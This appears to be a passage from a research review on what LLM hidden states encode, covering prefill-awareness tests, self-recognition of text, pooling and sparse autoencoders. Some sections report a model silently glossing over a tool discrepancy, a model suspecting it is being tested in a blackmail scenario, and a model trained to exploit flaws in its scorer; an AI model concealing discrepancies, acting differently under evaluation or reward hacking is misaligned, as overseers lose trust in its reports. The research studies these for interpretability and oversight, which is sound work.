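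G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition, but it may need nothing more than a response to surprise. They took a fixed context, added one token of varying likelihood, and measured how the entropy of the prediction changed from $H$ to $H'$. If $S$ is the surprise at the added token, the change roughly follows

$$\frac{H'-H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

A token that is more surprising than expected therefore makes the next prediction less certain. The constant $a$ was similar in chats and web text, and in the base model. In chats, $\beta$ was strongly negative, so entropy fell even when the token was exactly as surprising as expected. Steering the hidden states along a direction that represents surprise at the latest token also changed the output's entropy. This is causal evidence for one way a text's likelihood affects what the model computes next.

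The hidden states also differ. G. and Lindsey sorted states by quantities such as surprise and entropy, and averaged the states at each level to get a curve through the space of hidden states. They did this for the same model in the same chat format, once with its own replies and once with replies from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The curves kept much of their shape but lay in nearly perpendicular directions. A probe trained to detect surprise in replayed text could therefore fail on text the model is generating. But the replacement replies came from a much smaller model, so they probably also differed in quality and content, which could explain part of the difference in direction.

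### A word the model did not choose

If a model can compare a token with its earlier prediction, it might also be able to report a mismatch. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Claude models by writing a reply for them, which researchers call prefilling. He showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled the answer with a random word unrelated to the sentence, such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Claude Opus 4.1 typically called it an accident.

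Lindsey then repeated the test while adding a steering vector for "bread" to the hidden states at the sentence, before the inserted word. With the vector added, the model often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. The visible text was the same, so the difference must have come from the altered hidden states.

He ran this on 50 pairs of sentences and words, and counted how often the model disowned the word. In a range of layers just past the middle of the network, adding the matching vector lowered this rate more than adding the vector for a random other word. Adding the matching vector after the inserted word, at the tokens of the follow-up question, had no similar effect. The rate fell most in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and fell less in many of the other Claude models.

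In Lindsey's interpretation, the model checks the word against its earlier "intention", meaning its stored prediction of what it would say. Attention could do this if the word supplied the query and the prediction supplied the key. In ordinary use, the preceding text determines that prediction, so the check shows whether the word was likely, not who wrote it. An inserted word that the model was about to write anyway would pass, and an improbable word that the model had sampled could fail.

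Another possible explanation is that the vector for "bread" makes the sentence seem related to bread, which would make "bread" a reasonable reply even if the model had never planned it. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence correctly, but a model could do that and still associate the sentence with bread.

G. and Lindsey ran a related test without an artificial vector. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct the prompt "Think of a food" or "Describe haggis", then asked it whether someone else had written the start of its answer. When they inserted an opening about haggis after "Think of a food", the model classified the opening as prefilled. It no longer did so if, after the answer was complete, they replaced the cached keys and values of that prompt with those of "Describe haggis".

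Across five subjects, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap. Afterwards, it was 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four. The reverse swap made the model judge answers it had written freely to be prefilled in all eight subjects tested, though in some subjects this happened only when the swap was made at particular points.

The swapped vectors, which they describe as holding the model's intention, also hold the question. The model could therefore reach the same verdicts without a plan, by checking whether the answer fits the question. For example, an answer about pizza doesn't fit a request to describe haggis. The experiment does show that the verdict comes from a different mechanism than the drop in entropy. The part of the swap that lay along the directions for surprise and entropy had no effect on the verdict, while the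 remainder reproduced the full effect.

Critics doubt that such results amount to introspection. Their experiments concern Lindsey's injected-concept test, which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues adapted for the cache. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials where only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections too, which suggests that they detect something unusual rather than an intervention specifically. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) similarly found that models could notice an anomaly without reliably naming the concept.

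A general alarm doesn't explain the inserted-word result as easily, because the matching concept had more effect than a random one. But a simple comparison between the word and earlier hidden states would be enough to produce that result. Singh and colleagues would require evidence that the model represents facts about its own states, which the inserted-word test doesn't provide.

### Recognising its own writing

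A longer passage offers many more clues than one word. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct one-sentence news summaries and asked whether it had written them. It gave a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own summaries, and close to zero for human writing and for famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence. Famous texts are very easy for the model to predict, so it can't be classifying text as its own just because the text is predictable.

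However, the model was almost as likely to identify summaries by its base version as its own. It gave a probability of only 0.05 to having written summaries that the same network had produced in the character of a pirate, compared with 0.89 for those produced in the character of a librarian. The model seems to recognise the assistant's writing style, regardless of which weights produced the text.

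Other models also write much like assistants, which makes them harder to tell apart. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models on one another's text. It reports that they rarely answered "yes" when asked whether a text was their own, and that most scored below 90%, the score they would get by always answering "no" if the ten authors were equally likely. When asked which of the ten had written a text, they did about as well as chance.

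Whether a model can recognize its own text matters most when researchers insert text into the assistant's turn to see how the model continues. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, using harmless choices such as independent or blockbuster games. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven different wordings. They then inserted reasoning, the start of an answer or a complete earlier reply that argued for the other option, and asked the model whether it had written all of the assistant's text.

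Claude Opus 4.5 detected inserted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the type of insertion, and never misidentified its own text as inserted. Stronger prompting raised detection of inserted reasoning to 95%, but warning models about possible insertions produced more false alarms.

Models often returned to their usual choice without identifying the inserted text as foreign. In 49% of cases, Opus 4.5 did not follow the inserted reasoning, and in about half of those it still claimed to have written the reasoning. A model can resist without recognizing the text as foreign, because the question is still in the context and the model's usual preference can still influence each new prediction. In every model, resistance depended strongly on whether the inserted text opposed that preference. When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, changing its style, Claude models detected it more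 often but were not consistently more likely to resist it.

Some apparent recognition depends on incidental formatting. In one set of coding transcripts, the testing software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited those tags as a reason for disowning the messages, and removing the tags changed its answers substantially. Some models were also more likely to claim they had written a coding attempt if it had succeeded. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the coding transcripts, including most of its own successful ones.

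Wang, Mahajan and colleagues took existing conversations and replaced single assistant turns with text from a known source. Opus 4.6 did best of 14 models at telling original turns from replacements, with an AUC of 0.80. But when the researchers just asked the models to continue the conversations, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned a replaced turn, and they rarely did. So if a model doesn't object to replayed text, that is poor evidence that it treats the text as its own.

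## Can one hidden state be read as a summary?

The hidden state at the last token of a prompt or an answer need not summarize everything the model has processed so far, though researchers who train a probe on it treat it as if it did. The last token is a natural choice because the causal mask gives only the newest position access to the whole text. A recurrent network has to compress the past into the one vector it passes on, but a transformer can look up any earlier position in the key-value cache at the next step, so training puts little pressure on it to pack the whole past into the newest state.

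It is also easy to confuse the claim that such a state contains a piece of information with the claim that a simple method can extract it.

### What a state determines

Nikolaou and colleagues proved in 2025 that language models are injective, meaning that different prompts give different final states. Someone with unlimited computing time could therefore recover the whole prompt from its final state by running every possible prompt and comparing the results.

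The proof covers almost every setting of the weights, but it treats the entries of a vector as exact numbers, and real hardware rounds them. The 40,960-bit state of Gemma 3 4B can take $2^{40{,}960}$ values. The model's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens allows more texts of 2,500 tokens than that, so some of those texts must share a state. Nearly all of them are gibberish, though, so the limit may never matter in practice.

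Injectivity also doesn't guarantee that two states are far apart. Two long prompts that differ only in their third word could have final states that differ only in the last few digits. A state can determine the prompt without summarising it, just as 8,633 determines its prime factors without displaying them. The theorem therefore supports the claim that the information is in the state, but doesn't help us read it.

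### Reading later tokens from one state

In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal, Sun and colleagues tested how much of a model's upcoming output a single hidden state contains. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers that is now several generations old. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model should continue with "New York City". The state at "in" has to contain "New", because the model predicts "New" from it. They wanted to know whether it also contains "York".

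They tried several ways of recovering the later token from the hidden state. The simplest was a linear map from the state to the later prediction. They also copied the state into a run on an unrelated handwritten prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and let the model continue. Finally, they replaced the handwritten prompt with ten vectors they had trained to bring out the later token.

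The trained prompt recovered the token after next in just over 48% of cases. At the layer where it worked best, the linear map reached about 25% and the handwritten prompts about 20%, which is no better than guessing from counts of word pairs (20.1%). Both kinds of prompt were used with the same states and the real next token ("New") as input. Someone who had tried only the handwritten prompts would have concluded that the states contain almost nothing about the token after next.

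Accuracy also depended on the probability the model gave its next token. It was 26% where that probability was below 30%, and 95% where it was above 90%. The researchers tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably made the task easier. The next token was easiest to read at the last layer, and the token after it was easiest to read in the middle of the network.

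These results concern the next few words and don't show whether the state summarizes the 500 or so tokens before it.

### Averaging the states of an answer

Wang and colleagues' comparison of captions with pictures is a better test of that, because the score depends on whether the vectors reflect the subject of the whole answer. The researchers tried several kinds of pooling, or combining the states at many positions into one vector. The table shows the alignment with the vision model and the share of each caption's ten nearest captions that are also among its ten nearest by picture.

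| How the 128 generated states become one vector | Alignment | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.411 | 15.4% |
| Largest value of each coordinate | 0.351 | 12.4% |
| Average weighted by attention | 0.293 | 9.8% |
| Best single position | 0.291 | 9.1% |

The last row overstates how well a single state does, because Wang and colleagues picked the best position after comparing all of them with the pictures. The attention-weighted average scores barely better. If most of the attention weight falls on a few tokens, that average is close to the states at those tokens, which would explain the similar score.

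In a separate retrieval test, the averaged answer shared 12.1% of its ten nearest neighbours with the pictures, compared with 7.8% for the averaged caption, 6.2% for the last caption token and 2.9% for the last generated token. Chance is about 1%. The 12.1% seems to measure the same thing as the 15.4% in the table, so small differences between these figures are not very reliable. When the researchers clustered the captions, the last generated token again did worst, and its clusters barely matched those of the pictures.

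The last generated token probably gave a poor result because the researchers cut every answer off at 128 tokens, often mid-sentence, and a final-layer state mostly serves to predict the next token. Although the state can draw on the whole answer, the easiest information to read from it is what comes next. For example, the answer about the Poolbeg power station breaks off just after "Now". An answer about fried rice that also stopped at "Now" would probably have a similar state there, since similar words tend to follow.

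### Why averaging helps

Wang and colleagues think that different parts of an answer carry complementary information. To test this, they averaged the states in the first, middle and last third of each answer separately, which gives three vectors $\bar h^{(1)}$, $\bar h^{(2)}$ and $\bar h^{(3)}$, and mixed them:

$$\bar h(w) = w_1\bar h^{(1)} + w_2\bar h^{(2)} + w_3\bar h^{(3)}, \qquad w_j \ge 0,\quad w_1+w_2+w_3=1$$

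The possible weights for the three thirds of the answer form a triangle, with each corner putting all the weight on one third. Of the 210 points tested, those with the best alignment scores were inside the triangle, where all three thirds have some weight. The result was the same when the thirds were divided into smaller pieces, and for mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and descriptions of proteins.

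The result fits their explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. Suppose every state is the sum of the same content $s$ and some variation $n_t$ that depends on the particular token, and that this variation is independent from one position to the next and has $r$ times the variance of $s$. The correlation between $s$ and an average of $T$ states is then

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r/T}}$$

With $r = 3$ it is 0.50 for one state, 0.71 for three and 0.87 for nine. An equal mix of three such vectors, at the centre of the triangle, gives the best result, even though all three contain the same information.

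To control for noise, the researchers added random noise to the averaged vectors 100 times and compared the scores. The clean average scored higher than the noisy versions with the right pictures, but not with mismatched ones. Like the earlier test with mismatched pictures, this shows that averaging doesn't raise the score of unrelated vectors. Averaging could still work by cancelling the variation between tokens and leaving the content they share. Adding noise lowered the score with the right pictures, so removing noise should raise it.

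Two other mixing tests are relevant here. Combining three answers to the same caption, each sampled with a different random seed, raised alignment above that of any one answer. These answers probably contain much the same facts, so the gain could come from either source. The gain was larger when the researchers combined answers about three different regions of one image, which suggests that complementary content helps when the answers contain it. It is still unclear how much of the gain within a single answer comes from such content.

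Averaging over layers, by contrast, did only about as well as using the best single layer. This suggests that the states at different layers have more information in common than the states at different tokens do.

Averaging the prompt states didn't help either. Because of the causal mask, only the last few have access to nearly the whole caption, and averaging dilutes them with the rest. The states at the opening words, "Imagine what it would look like to see:", are identical for all 1,024 captions, so they can't help tell the captions apart. Wang and colleagues cite a supporting finding by Springer and colleagues that repeating a prompt gives better vectors. Tokens in the second copy can attend to the whole of the first.

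The averaged vector is the best summary Wang and colleagues found, and it is useful to researchers, but it isn't a state the model ever computes. They note that it can't be fed back in to continue the text, probably because it is unlike any state the model produces during generation.

Averaging also has a drawback, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) measured in a preliminary experiment. The researchers averaged Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's states over whole conversation turns and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. In one conversation, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model answers 95 instead of 88. The strongest features of an ordinary autoencoder, which works on one token at a time, were about digits and arithmetic. The strongest feature for the averaged turn was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

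A language model judged both sets of features and preferred the averaged ones as a complete description of the turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 95% of the time with the single-token features and 74% with the averaged ones. The averaged features better describe what the turn is about but lose some of the details that identify it.

### States late in a text are different

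If a single state were a running summary, we would expect it to change as the text gets longer. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) collected the states of two pretrained models at each position across many texts and estimated their intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways they vary. This dimension rose steadily with position, but it barely changed in artificial data whose statistics stay constant over time.

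Lubana and colleagues take this to mean that states contain more information later in a text. The measurement supports that only indirectly, because it describes the collection of states at one position, not any single state. Texts have had more room to diverge by their 500th token than by their fifth, which would also make the states vary in more ways.

They also measured how much of a state its predecessors can account for. If $P_t$ projects onto the space spanned by the states at earlier positions, the share explained is

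$$1 - \frac{\|x_t - P_t x_t\|^2}{\|x_t\|^2}$$

where $x_t$ is the state at position $t$. With 500 preceding tokens it reached up to 80%. Some of this is automatic, since any 500 independent vectors cover part of the space. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, 500 random ones would explain about 12%. The formula also chooses the best mixture of earlier states after looking at $x_t$, so it measures overlap and isn't a forecast. Still, 80% is far above 12%, and most of what distinguishes a late state seems to be already present in the states before it.

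This helps explain the pooling results. If neighbouring states share a large, slowly changing part and each also has a smaller part of its own, averaging them keeps the shared part and cancels much of the rest.

### What sparse autoencoders assume

Standard sparse autoencoders don't make use of this overlap. Training looks for a set of directions $D$ and, at each position, a list of feature strengths $z_t$ that together minimise

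$$\sum_t \Big( \|x_t - D z_t\|^2 + \lambda R(z_t) \Big)$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the state, and $R$ penalises active features. Lubana and colleagues point out that this is the same as looking for the most probable features under a particular assumption about which features are likely in advance. Since the penalties add up over positions, the corresponding probabilities multiply:

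$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \propto \prod_t e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

A product with one factor per position treats positions as independent, so a feature's activity at one token makes no difference to its chance of being active at the next. But in a passage about Harry Potter, a feature for wizards that is active at one token is very likely to be active at the next. Every factor also has the same form, which implies the same expected number of active features in the autoencoder at token 5 as at token 5,000.

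The assumption is a preference that the data can override. If the states at ten successive tokens all point towards wizards, the first term of the objective will push the autoencoder to use the wizard feature at all ten. A fixed limit on the number of active features is stricter. Lubana and colleagues prove that if the number of directions in which the states vary locally is at least as large as this limit, an accurate autoencoder must switch between sets of features, even for states that lie close together. The active features could then change suddenly from one token to the next when the state itself had moved only slightly.

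Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each state in two. A learned attention step computes a context direction $c_t$ from the earlier states, and the state's projection onto it is the predictable part:

$$x_t^{\text{pred}} = \frac{\langle x_t, c_t\rangle}{\|c_t\|^2}\,c_t, \qquad x_t^{\text{new}} = x_t - x_t^{\text{pred}}$$

If $x_t = (3,4)$ and $c_t = (1,0)$, the predictable part is $(3,0)$ and the new part is $(0,4)$. Only the new part has to be sparse and independent over time. The predictable part may stay the same over several pages of text.

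Lubana and colleagues report that the predictable part tracks slowly changing information, such as where one event in a story ends and the next begins. It also gives the right structure for garden-path sentences, which mislead readers at first (e.g. "The old man the boats"). Ordinary sparse autoencoders do poorly on such tasks. The new part can be interpreted much like the features of an ordinary autoencoder.

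The figures for dimension and overlap were measured while the models were only reading text from the Pile, a large collection of existing writing. A model can usually predict its own words better than someone else's, so the predictable share might well be larger during generation. The measurements don't show whether it is, and they are poor evidence of how fast states change while a model writes.

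### How long content stays readable

Two tools that Anthropic published in 2026 describe single hidden states in words, so researchers can follow a piece of content from token to token. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in a few paragraphs and another to rebuild the state from the description. The rebuilt states captured 60% to 80% of the variance. Because training rewards only accurate rebuilding, the descriptions need not be true, and they often include false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included the name of a chronicle that does not appear in the text. Claims about the general theme were more accurate.

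Some claims recur for much longer than others. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote in it. In one, they mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the first plausible hint of Russian in the prompt.

In another transcript, a code tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the difference. Descriptions referring to deception appeared at the token where the model gave its answer, but at no earlier token. The researchers therefore interpreted this as the model detecting a discrepancy, not as a plan to deceive.

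Descriptions can also omit content that the model states in nearby text. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail someone, Opus 4.6 often wrote that it suspected a test. The descriptions showed this suspicion less often than the text did, and even those of tokens right next to the written remark didn't mention it. The researchers had sampled 50 tokens from answers several thousand tokens long. If content is readable at a fraction $f$ of positions, a random sample of 50 misses it with probability $(1-f)^{50}$, which is 61% for $f = 1\%$ and 8% for $f = 5\%$.

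Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a relative of the logit lens. Instead of treating a middle-layer state as if it were a final one, they estimated how a small change to it affects the final states at the same and all later positions, averaged over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \text{average over prompts and positions } s \ge t \text{ of } \frac{\partial h_s^{(L)}}{\partial h_t^{(\ell)}}$$

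$h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $L$ is the last layer. Applying $J_\ell$ and then the unembedding matrix to a state ranks the words that the state makes more likely, now or later. In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. At "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", the top word across a range of layers was "orange". In the last few layers at the same position, it was "edly", the next piece of "crookedly".

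The top word tends to stay the same from one position to the next only in the middle layers, from a little over a third of the way up to just short of the top. To see what displaces it, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which of them ranked in the top 25 at any of those layers. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far ranked that high at a time, and only one or two at any single layer. When all 80 words came from one category, nearly all of them ranked that high after the first few, including words the model had not reached yet. When the list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words. Words stayed readable for as long as their category lasted, so time alone doesn't explain why the animals disappeared.

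These readings reflect the current topic more than the exact words of the text. After the single word "shark", the ranking already included "whale" and "submarine", so a word in the ranking may not have appeared in the text. The model can still use a word that has dropped out of the ranking, because later tokens can attend to the position where it appeared.

Part of what persists seems to travel from position to position through attention. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that copy this kind of content most faithfully. At the worst-affected layers, 67% of the top 25 words stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads. The model's most probable next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

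The part of the state that the researchers could express in words never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, but it had most of the effect on what the model reported. In one test, they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped the representation of its choice for another one. The replacement was among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials when they changed only the part they could express in words, and in 5% when they changed only the rest, which held about 93% of the variance. A method can therefore explain most of a state's variance and still miss what matters for the next answer.

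A reader can also make the opposite mistake and assume that information missing from the ranking is missing from the hidden state. Claude can continue a passage with fixed line widths and break each line at about the right place, which requires some count of characters. The ranking contained no numbers while Claude did this, but numbers appeared when the researchers asked how long the line was. Changing those numbers changed Claude's answer but not the line breaks, so the model must have also kept the count in another form that this tool couldn't read.

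### What to report and test

Anyone who reports what a hidden state contains should give its position in the text, say whether it comes from before or after the word in question, and explain how they chose that position. A reading that recurs at neighbouring tokens deserves more trust. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions against the text and found that true claims recurred over the preceding ten tokens more often than false ones. But a real signal can appear at a single token, as with the code tool, so a reading that doesn't recur needs a separate test before anyone dismisses it.

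The choice of layer alone can determine what a description of a hidden state reveals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied a model that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers. Descriptions of states just below the middle of the network mentioned this motive. Descriptions of states two thirds of the way up mentioned particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive. Failing to find information in one layer is therefore weak evidence that it is missing from the network.

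A report should also describe the context, including any text before the passage under study. Gurnee and colleagues showed a model the same passage after two different questions. When asked which word comes next, the model correctly continued with an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the readings. When asked what part of speech comes next, the word appeared at three positions in the passage. For generated text, a report should also say whether the tested model wrote it, for the reasons given in the last section.

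A probe that works at the start of a conversation may fail later, and Lampinen and colleagues found that it can even give the opposite answer. Researchers can test for this by inserting questions with known answers at several points in the same context and applying the original probe at each one. If it fails at some point, they can train a new probe on states from that point and test it on other questions. If the new probe succeeds, the information is still in the state and only its direction has changed. If the new probe also fails, the information may be in the state in a form the probe can't read, or it may be stored at an earlier position, where attention can retrieve it when it is needed to answer a question.
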